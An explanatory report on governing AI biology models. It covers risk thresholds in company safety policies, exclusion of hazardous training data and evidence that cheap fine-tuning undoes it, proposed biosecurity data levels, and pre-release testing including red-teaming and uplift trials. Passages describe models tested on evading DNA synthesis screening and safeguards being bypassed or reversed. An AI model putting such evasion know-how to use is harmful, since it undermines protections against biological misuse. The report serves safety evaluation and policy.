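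Training data is a better early sign of hazard for biological models, because a developer can examine it before spending anything on training. A group that plans to train on new measurements of dangerous viruses can expect a high rating and arrange for hosting in advance. The data doesn't fully determine what a model can do, since two teams can learn very different amounts from the same data, and a model can sometimes generalise to organisms it never saw. One of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed therefore overstated the link by describing biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of their training data.

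Rivera favours capability thresholds because what a model can do ultimately matters most. These thresholds need good tests, but many biological tools have no agreed tests. A sensible developer would use computing power or data to decide which models to examine, then use tests to decide which to restrict. The NTI framework already combines data and capability, but it doesn't use computing power as a measure of risk.

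### If-then rules

A developer can also decide what to do about a dangerous ability before any model has it. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), a RAND paper by Jeffrey Lee and five other researchers, sets out such a plan as an "if-then" framework. It defines a risk threshold for each of several hazardous capabilities of biological tools and links the capabilities to policy responses, including preparations that policymakers can make in advance.

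Lee and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific advances in AI-enabled biology, and that existing rules cannot respond to a new hazardous capability in near real time. Their plan is for governments as well as developers. An if-then rule can commit a government to act when a capability arrives, whoever built the tool, whereas an NTI rating is guidance for a developer on how to share one tool.

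The idea was already popular among specialists. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that workshop participants strongly supported if-then frameworks and wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable signs of risk. The US National Academies had recommended that the government watch datasets as well as models. For example, if someone collected a dataset that made a particular capability possible, officials would start looking for that capability. This could give earlier warning than testing finished models, because the dataset often has to exist before anyone can train the model.

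Once a company has built a valuable model, its staff have a strong incentive to decide that it isn't quite dangerous enough to restrict. Agreeing on a written rule beforehand makes that harder. But the rule works only for dangers that somebody thought to list, and somebody has to notice when a tool reaches a threshold, which takes a lot of monitoring when there are so many tools.

### The thresholds of the large AI companies

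Companies that build general-purpose models already use a form of if-then rule. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. For such models, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, continual attempts to find weaknesses, and security measures against theft of the weights.

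CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons. In Anthropic's example, the model lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities develop one from start to finish without recruiting any of the perhaps few hundred world-class specialists. Anthropic would then extend protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to more kinds of use. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share ideas with policymakers for early detection and response.

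The same policy describes what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do at each threshold, and for CB-2 this is much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unconditionally on its own, because if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the industry moves. This argument has some merit, but a company can use it to excuse nearly any decision to continue. As a partial check, Anthropic requires the board and a separate oversight trust to approve the risk report when the argument that other companies' models already pose the risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

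Neither threshold obliges Anthropic to limit who may use a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that the policy did not require the company to withhold that model. Anthropic withheld it largely because of its abilities in computer security. The company thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even with a general release. Its later models show that a highly rated model can still be released widely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

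OpenAI's lower threshold closely resembles CB-1. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The higher level, "Critical", applies to models that could help experts create dangerous new threats or could carry out the whole process without people. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

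Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can give attackers with low to medium resources help that could lead to severe harm. Before widely releasing such a model, the company must produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company also sets earlier alert thresholds so that it has time to prepare.

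There is no simple conversion between these thresholds, which describe people, and the NTI levels, which describe tools. A protein model that only returns sequences could hardly reach CB-1 by itself because it cannot coach a beginner, but it might still be at NTI level 4. A model such as GPT-Rosalind falls under its maker's policy, but none of these company policies cover a protein model from a university laboratory.

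Some of the definitions also fix the baseline for uplift, so that a company cannot declare a model safe merely because its competitors have released something similar. Anthropic measures uplift for CB-2 against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI measures it for its "High" level against the tools of 2021.

The definitions have changed more often. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By July 2026 its higher threshold was about replacing scarce specialists, after a revision in May that Anthropic (2026) says was meant to track the threat more closely. The newer wording gives testers something more definite to look for. But if two models a year apart are both reported to fall short of the higher threshold, outsiders cannot assume that it was defined the same way for both.

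### Acting before there is proof

Developers rarely get clear proof that a model is dangerous, since the most direct proof would be an attack. They can either wait for strong evidence of danger before restricting a model or restrict it when they can no longer show that it is safe. Precautionary classification means treating a model as though it had crossed a threshold without establishing that it has.

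In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions without confirming that their models had hazardous capabilities. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Later system cards use similar wording. In 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

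Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model, and B the benefit lost by restricting it. Restriction is worthwhile when p × H is greater than B. If H is a thousand times B, a developer should restrict the model whenever p exceeds 0.1%, whereas waiting for proof of danger would delay restriction until p was close to 100%.

Nobody can estimate well how likely a model is to cause harm or how severe that harm would be. A high enough guess at the severity would justify restricting almost any biology model, even a harmless structure predictor. A precautionary restriction should therefore require specific evidence, such as a listed misuse scenario or a worrying test result. It also needs a way to end, because a developer can almost never prove that a model is harmless.

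Precautionary restrictions do the least harm when the developer hosts the model, because the company can relax them later, as Anthropic did with its biology block on Claude Fable 5. The case for caution is stronger with open weights, because nobody can recall them after release. Yet open biological models often come from academics who cannot afford the tests that might show their models don't need restriction.

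Anthropic has been less willing to classify its models as CB-2 as a precaution. In September 2026 it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. According to an outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of the case for this classification rested on manual tests in which the model failed to show the strategic judgement, original ideas and reliable technical advice of a real expert. These are reasonable criteria, but they rely heavily on the judgement of a few testers.

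*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic introduced protections for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to both thresholds, although it had concluded that the model met only CB-1. The essay proposes keeping the two thresholds as firm limits and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles for an attacker. This would turn Anthropic's informal habit of exceeding the safeguards its classifications call for into a rule that outsiders could check. It would also create more boundaries to argue over, but a mistake at one of them would matter less because each step would change the safeguards only modestly.

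## Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer who expects a model to be dangerous can leave hazardous material out of its training data. Few biological models have any safeguards. Among those that do, Epoch AI finds that filtering training data is one of the more common ones and that screening users' requests is rare. Unlike screening, filtering remains in place after the developer releases the model's weights.

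### Why it suits open-weight models

Most other safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 server doesn't allow predictions for certain viral proteins, as *Protein Set Transformer* notes. Google can enforce this rule because it owns the server. A developer can also train a language model to refuse dangerous requests. This training stays in the weights when they are shared, but users can often undo it cheaply. *Deep Ignorance*, an article from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when people use the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

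Excluding hazardous data from training changes what a model learns. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects biological AI tools to keep depending on patterns learned from large datasets. If a protein model cannot infer from general principles how viral proteins behave, excluding those proteins from its training data should limit what it can do with them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing model weights. A developer that overestimates how well filtering works may therefore release weights it should have kept private.

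### Choosing, removing and testing

The developer first decides what is sensitive. For a protein or genome model this can be fairly mechanical, because public databases record which organism a sequence came from, and the developer can drop whole groups of organisms. Text is harder to sort, since a dangerous passage may appear in an otherwise ordinary virology paper. Some companies have asked specialists for help. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes giving AI developers lists of dangerous biological topics to use in filtering. Publishing such lists would be unwise, but keeping them private makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they cover too much or too little.

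The developer then removes the material and trains the model on the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of general-purpose language models with 6.9 billion parameters, combined a keyword list with a classifier trained to recognise high-risk text. According to Christ Church, Oxford, this removed 8–9% of the training data. A developer who later finds that the filter was badly chosen may have to retrain the model from scratch, which is expensive for a large model.

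Finally, the developer tests whether filtering reduced the hazardous ability without reducing the useful ability. The best comparison is with an otherwise identical model trained on all the data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment like this at Anthropic, which removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new language models on what remained. On a test of harmful capabilities, filtering cut the model's lead over random guessing by a third, which left most of the measured ability in place. The model's useful abilities held up.

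*Deep Ignorance* reported stronger results. Its filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to later training on the excluded material as models with earlier safeguards. Stephen Casper of AISI, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford press release that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the study found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Exclusion is therefore a weaker protection for a general-purpose model with internet access than for one working from memory.

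### ESM3 and Evo 2

The best-known examples of data exclusion in biology are ESM3 (2024) and Evo 2 (2025). The company EvolutionaryScale built ESM3 in several sizes, the largest with 98 billion parameters, and published a small version with 1.4 billion.

EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says that the company removed data related to viruses from the small model's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The company also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. Anyone who wanted the weights had to fill in a form with their name, country, affiliation and intended use, and accept a non-commercial licence.

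The developers justified the open release mainly by the benefits of open science. Their announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, says that sharing research and code speeds up progress and helps people understand and reduce risk. It lists discoveries that other scientists had made with earlier open ESM models. In one, BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted a model to look for worrying COVID-19 variants, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. This example is a good argument for openness, but it also shows a drawback of leaving viruses out of the training data, since the open ESM3 is presumably a worse starting point for similar projects.

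Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) announced the open release of Evo 2, then the largest AI model in biology, along with its training data, code and weights. According to the announcement, the scientists excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. Later papers specify that these were viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. The training data still included viruses that infect bacteria.

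The Evo 2 team checked that the exclusion had worked. ScienceBlog reported that the model did poorly on the excluded kinds of virus and no better than chance on some tasks. When testers tried to get viral proteins from it, they received sequences that the team called "effectively random". The model could still tell harmless mutations in a breast cancer gene from potentially harmful ones with over 90% accuracy. The team offered the exclusion as a response to the risks of an open model. This seemed reasonable in early 2025, when few people had tested how long such a safeguard would last.

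Later work has weakened the case for filtering. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) called its effectiveness unclear, particularly against determined users. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which Evo 2 regained a modest ability with human viruses after further training, and conclude that filtering alone is insufficient. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly argues that such measures slow or deter misuse but don't block it.

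Exclusion is also voluntary, and some academic groups have decided against it. The developers of Protein Set Transformer, a model for studying viruses, trained it on viral data and judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training set infect humans. The models described in *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* were also trained on data that included human pathogens. Their developers considered them much less risky than Evo because they are meant to analyse sequences, not write new ones. A virology model trained without viral data would be useless, so these groups had to choose between publishing the model and restricting it.

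### The AI Security Institute's experiment

Nobody knew how well Evo 2 would have done on the tests without the filter, because nobody had trained the same model with the viruses included. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for protein models. The researchers, from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions, trained filtered and unfiltered models that were otherwise alike, and published the study in October 2026.

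The team used the design of ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3, which learns by guessing hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The team trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. It trained some versions on the full protein database and others on filtered copies. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries. The widest removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, about 4.8%. At the largest size, the team used only the two widest filters.

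The researchers ran three kinds of test on the models, each with viral and non-viral proteins. They measured how well a model guessed hidden amino acids and compared its predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. They also checked whether they could tell from a model's internal workings which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

Filtering made models of every size worse at guessing amino acids in viral proteins, but made almost no difference for other proteins. It had a clear effect on predictions about mutations only in the two largest models. The score for these predictions measures how closely the model's ranking of mutations matched the laboratory's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average viral score by 0.124. It also cut accuracy on the contact test by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins,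 while accuracy on other proteins rose slightly.

The effect grew with the size of the model. Scaling up from 8 million to 3 billion parameters made the unfiltered model considerably better at predicting viral mutations. The filtered model improved only 36% as much, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, it improved 99% as much as the unfiltered model. This is encouraging for developers of large models, who might have feared that a bigger model would infer the missing biology from the remaining data.

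Surprisingly, a developer can get much of the effect of a wide filter from a narrow one, while giving up very little data. In the model with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed about 40 times as many entries as the narrowest but increased the error on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times as much. This result also casts some doubt on the argument that a model is safe because human viruses make up only a tiny share of its training data, because they made up a tiny share here too and leaving them out still increased the error on viral proteins.

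However, the effect of filtering varied widely between viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for roughly three quarters of the largest model's drop in accuracy at guessing viral amino acids. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had affected performance on mutations. ESM-2 was best at retroviruses to begin with, so its performance on them had more room to fall. A developer who reports one average score for "viruses" might mislead readers about how much filtering affects any particular family.

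Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, restored almost all of the performance on amino acids and mutations that filtering had removed. This took less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. AISI's summary describes filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable". The paper's abstract is less gentle, calling it "not durable" against someone with modest computing resources and access to relevant data. The cost rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. But even a hundredfold increase would leave it below $8,000, which a small organisation could afford.

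They also estimated that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. Casper's statement about the filter therefore now looks too strong, although the filter was far tougher than earlier safeguards.

The study has limits. The team trained each version only once and used a single model design that is relatively weak on viruses. It trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, and the trend in the data suggests that longer training would have increased the filter's effect. Most importantly, the tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody has established how that skill translates into an ability to cause harm. Making a weapon takes far more than recovering a test score, but a developer who cites a low score as evidence of safety can hardly dismiss the recovered score as meaningless.

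Filtering is still worth doing when the model keeps its useful abilities, because it takes few resources and may stop people who don't know how to reverse it. But filtering alone is a poor reason to publish a model that would otherwise deserve restricted access. Maiwald and colleagues also describe an alternative that suits staged release better. A developer can confine hazardous knowledge to a small part of a model during training and then remove that part before release. One training run then produces a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else.

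### Biosecurity Data Levels

If a filtered model can relearn what it missed, the data it would need to do so is worth protecting too. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes a five-level framework for protecting such data. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. A smaller group developed the five levels, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the larger group had endorsed the framework.

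A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which classify data by what an AI model could be expected to learn from it. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | Data covered, in outline | Proposed access rule |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | No restrictions |
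| BDL-1 | General sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Data on the traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accreditation of the user's identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on the traits of viruses from families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural forms, from families that could cause human pandemics | Pre-screening |

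The technical protections also increase with the level. At BDL-1 they include access logs and limits on how much a user can download. From BDL-3 upwards, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system already common in health research. Approved users send their code to the system instead of downloading the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid users from removing the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Such a model could not be released with open weights, so the data rules would partly determine in advance how it could be released.

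The rules would cover only newly created data. The US Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and apply them to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, using a simple tool if possible, and a committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. Researchers could appeal to an independent body.

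The levels assume that a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its genome alone, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues rank data on what viruses do above plain sequences. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and say the scheme would need revision if models can learn enough that way. AISI's models were trained only on sequences, yet the larger unfiltered ones became noticeably better at predicting the effects of viral mutations. This is far short of predicting how a virus spreads among people, but it suggests that plain sequences may deserve more attention than their second-lowest level implies.

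### Objections to controlling data

Open data lets scientists check each other's work and build on it quickly, which matters most in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, examines how the proposal would have worked in the early days of that outbreak. The companion paper proposes in response that officials lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. This would help once everyone agrees that there is an outbreak, but less in the first days, when a few laboratories are trying to understand an unfamiliar pathogen and may also need restricted data on related viruses. An exemption that took effect automatically, with the paperwork afterwards, would answer the objection better than one that required a decision first.

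The proposal's supporters say it would restrict little ordinary research, since most biological data would stay at BDL-0. They also suggest that controls on data could make models more open, because a developer would have less reason to withhold a filtered model if the data needed to reverse the filtering were hard to get. This argument is sound for new kinds of data that only a few laboratories can produce.

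The burden on universities is harder to dismiss. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves cite the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. The deadlines and appeals in the proposal are meant to prevent similar problems. Secure computing at the scale AI training requires is also expensive, so they want Congress to fund a shared platform, with user fees covering some of its running costs. Without that money, small laboratories would bear much of the cost.

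Money wouldn't change scientists' career incentives. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier article by the same Virginia academic, who sits on promotion committees, says that these committees reward open code and open weights. Persuading them to do even that took years, and most would not count a managed release as a comparable achievement. The article makes this point about models, but a young scientist who puts a dataset behind an approval process could face the same difficulty.

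Another objection is that the data is already public. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who signed the Asilomar anniversary statement, agrees that trying to remove existing data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm research and public health. But Yassif argues that most of the data needed to train future biological models doesn't exist yet, so controls can still affect what those models learn. This argument is persuasive for future models, but Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data for protein language models is in the public domain. Rules for new data would therefore do little to strengthen the filters in models like the ones they tested.

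Yassif says it is also an open question how much new data the rules would have to cover. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) warn in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms might also contribute to advanced capabilities. If so, a narrow scheme would miss part of the danger, but broadening it would remove its best defence against the charge of harming open science. AISI's experiment gives some support to a narrow scheme. When the team left out only some viruses, performance fell mainly on the families it had removed, and the models did not readily make up for the missing data by learning from other families. However, the largest model in the study had 3 billion parameters, compared with Evo 2's 40 billion.

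## Testing a model before release

Filtering the training data may weaken a model, but the developer still has to find out what the finished model can do. Developers and outside evaluators use four main kinds of test for general-purpose models and those tuned for a science. Written questions are the cheapest, followed by computer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Trials with human participants and long sessions with experts cost far more but resemble real misuse more closely. No test resembles it very closely, because evaluators can't responsibly ask a participant to make a weapon.

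### Written questions

A written test measures what a model knows. Experts write questions that are hard to answer with a search engine, and evaluators mark the model's answers against an agreed key. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, with a focus on troubleshooting experiments. It leaves out overtly hazardous material.

A model's score on such a test means little without the scores of human experts. Some of SecureBio's questions have several correct answers, and a model has to select all of them. Anthropic reports that experts average 22.1% on the virology test, so a model that scores 50% has more than twice the experts' average.

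SecureBio used this test and three others on GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, before OpenAI released it. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints, versions of the model saved during development. OpenAI switched off its filters for biological content during the tests so that blocked answers would not hide what the model could do. The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on the virology test, 56.2% on molecular biology and 64.7% on work with human pathogens. It also scored 53.2% on 96 questions about rare knowledge that SecureBio says only a handful of world-class experts have. It beat every human expert on all four tests, except one who had answered only two of the 96 questions.

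The model's win over every expert is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the experts answered only some of the questions. Written questions also leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard, and someone who can explain exactly why a cell culture died may still fail to keep the next one alive.

Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. An older model, Claude Opus 4, refused more than 90% of the questions on human pathogens but did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest. SecureBio's corrected scores count only the questions a model answered, and those may well be the easier ones.

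Small differences between models' test scores are often meaningless. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. A gap this small is therefore a poor reason for a developer to change who can use a model.

Written tests are more useful for clearing weak chatbots for release than for assessing the leading models. A model that knows little virology can hardly coach a beginner in it. But the leading models now score far above the average expert, and a further rise from 52% to 58%, for example, is weak evidence that a model has become more dangerous.

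### Computer tasks for agents

An agent test measures whether a model can use software to do a task, rather than answer questions about it. The evaluator gives the model a goal, tools and a computer, then checks what it produces. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested eight leading models on three such tasks.

Each model attempted three tasks, ten times each, and software marked the results against fixed criteria. The first task was to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a longer sequence. The second was to write code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The third was to design fragments that DNA suppliers' screening systems would fail to recognise.

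For the baseline, Liu and colleagues hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, all of whom had programmed in Python for at least two years. The biologists had up to five hours for each task, could not use AI, and received $200 per task. They worked 175 hours in total.

| Task | Experts' mean score (out of 1) | Results of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 (12 people) | Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the samples it answered |
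| Getting past DNA screening | 0.22 (13 people) | The models' weakest task, with many refusals |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 (9 people) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores |

Liu and colleagues report that all the models beat the median expert on all three tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of the screening task, so they have no meaningful score on it. Opus 4.6 also refused more than half the samples of the fragment design task, so its perfect score covers less than half of that test.

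The experts may have done badly partly because few people are good at both molecular biology and programming. Those who used all five hours earned $40 an hour, a weak incentive for somebody with a PhD. A biologist and a programmer working together would be a fairer baseline for what an organised group could do without AI.

The models did best on tasks with published instructions. They had more trouble with the screening task, which has no published protocol and requires some invention. These results are mildly reassuring about new threats, but much less so about known ones.

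Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the code, a human assistant passed back any error messages, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The model did better than it had in simulation, perhaps because it had not always checked its work there. An agent test can therefore underestimate a model if the evaluator gives it a poor working environment.

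A test can also overestimate a model's abilities. Liu and colleagues recommend automatic marking because it is quick and repeatable, but Anthropic plans to drop SecureBio's DNA screening test from future system cards. The company thinks the marking may reject some designs that would work and accept others that would not. Even a correctly marked success may be of little practical use to a malicious actor. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-5.6 without safeguards did better on this test than any earlier model, but judged that the model's approach would be inconvenient for such an actor to carry out.

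GPT-5.5's results on agent tasks were harder to interpret than its scores on written tests. It equalled or beat GPT-5.4 on all three parts of ABC-Bench but set no records, and it sometimes made simple programming errors. SecureBio also tested it on ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which an agent uses specialised models such as AlphaFold 3 in a protein design project. GPT-5.5 seemed about as good as the other leading models, but it refused so often that SecureBio had little data to analyse. Some refusals still contained part of the answer, so the refusal rate was an unreliable measure of how much the model had helped.

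Most tests also use tidier data than scientists have. Many have used charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas ordinary laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations. An agent that can read published figures may be much less help in interpreting a failed experiment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that require an agent to interpret raw experimental data.

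### Trials with and without the model

An uplift trial comes close to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm, which is what a developer most wants to know. It needs a comparison group that has internet access but not the model, to separate the model's help from what participants could have done without it.

Researchers had run at least 11 such trials in biology by mid-2026. RAND and OpenAI ran two of the early ones, and Anthropic has since run several on its own models. The table lists two early trials, the largest laboratory trial, and a recent trial with experts.

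| Trial | Participants | AI models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning on paper (RAND, 2024) | 36 people, from novices to experts | Two publicly available language models | No significant difference |
| Planning on paper (OpenAI, 2024) | 50 people with PhD-level expertise and 50 students | A research version of GPT-4 | Small gains, not significant |
| Laboratory tasks (2026) | 153 novices | Models from mid-2025 | About 1.42 times the success rate, not significant |
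| Planning on paper (Anthropic, 2026) | 33 PhD-level biologists | Claude models up to Mythos Preview | Average score of 64% with AI and 37% without, a significant difference |

In the laboratory trial, people with AI succeeded an estimated 42% more often on a typical task, but the uncertainty ranges from 26% less often to 162% more often. The trial therefore neither established uplift nor ruled it out. The clearest gain was in growing cells.

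A modest gain on each task could add up to a large gain over a whole project. If a project has five independent steps that must all succeed, and AI multiplies the chance of success at each step by 1.42, it multiplies the chance of finishing by 1.42⁵, or nearly six. Hardly anyone in either group completed the whole series of laboratory tasks, so the trial provides little evidence on whether gains build up this way. They may not, because one step that AI cannot help with could stop everyone. A smaller laboratory trial, with ten novices, also found a slight benefit that could easily have been due to chance.

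Novices gained much more from AI in the 2026 trial of computer-based tasks, where those with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the AI models working alone, so the participants' involvement lowered performance. A trial like this may underestimate what a novice could achieve by handing the whole task to an agent.

The safeguards on a model also affect what a trial measures. RAND's participants used public models that sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI gave its participants a version with fewer restrictions. A trial with the safeguards on estimates the risk from the product as released, and a trial with them off estimates how high the risk could be if the safeguards failed. A developer needs both estimates to decide who should have access.

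Experts are the least studied group, and they are expensive and hard to recruit. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained 0.88 points out of 10 for accuracy and students gained 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 trial found a clear benefit for biologists with PhDs, but even their best plans were not fully workable. As of mid-2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of whether AI helps experienced biologists at the laboratory bench. This is a serious gap because experts already have the practical skills that novices lack, so a model might make them dangerous well before it could make a beginner dangerous.

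Nearly all these trials tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the laboratory trial with 153 people used models more than a year older than GPT-6.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. A finding that older models gave little help is therefore weak evidence about these newer ones. Evidence of strong uplift should stay relevant for longer because the next model is unlikely to be less capable, although better safeguards may stop people from getting the same help.

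Trials are slow, so developers do not run them for every release. Anthropic says it may omit them for a model that does not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. The biological results in its system card for Claude Opus 5 come from automated tests. Yet the company later described Opus 5 as its previous frontier on an index of general ability, where the model scored slightly above Mythos 5. Although the gap was well within the margin of error, it shows how hard it is to decide in advance which models can safely be released without trials.

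### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers try to get dangerous help from a model. Their sessions are open-ended, so an expert can follow up a suspicious answer, catch a subtle mistake or notice an ability that nobody thought to test. Anthropic asks its red-teamers to rate the uplift in each scenario from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. They rate the resulting plan's feasibility separately, from 0 to 3.

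Red-teamers compare a model with a baseline that is mostly their own estimate of what a good colleague would have said, or of how long the same work would have taken without the model, and these estimates vary from person to person. Three chemistry experts tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of 0. With only three ratings, an outsider cannot tell whether the third expert was unlucky, used the model badly or saw something the others missed.

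SecureBio's manual assessment of GPT-5.5 was also small. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours with the two checkpoints. They found that the model could plan research at the level of an ambitious postdoctoral project. In one case, its proposed experiments largely matched a follow-up study that had not yet been published, so the model was very unlikely to have copied them from the literature.

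The three scientists thought the model would probably be of limited help to novices because it tended to withhold practical details. An experienced person might still benefit from its advice on research direction and design tools. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan remained a critical concern. But the team did not make a concerted attempt to get past the model's refusals, so the 22 hours of testing are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could obtain.

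Experts can also make a model look more capable than it would in a beginner's hands. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge Claude's recommendations caught more of its mistakes, while others carried the mistakes into their plans. When an expert corrects an error out of habit, reviewers rate the finished plan as more feasible than one a novice would have produced. Anthropic's own science fellows also did some red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

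### Harmless proxies for specialised models

Most of these tests only work on models that can hold a conversation, which a protein model cannot do. Testers instead have to compare its predictions with laboratory measurements, or have a laboratory make some of its designs. Directly testing the most worrying abilities would be dangerous, because proving that a model can design a more harmful virus would require making one.

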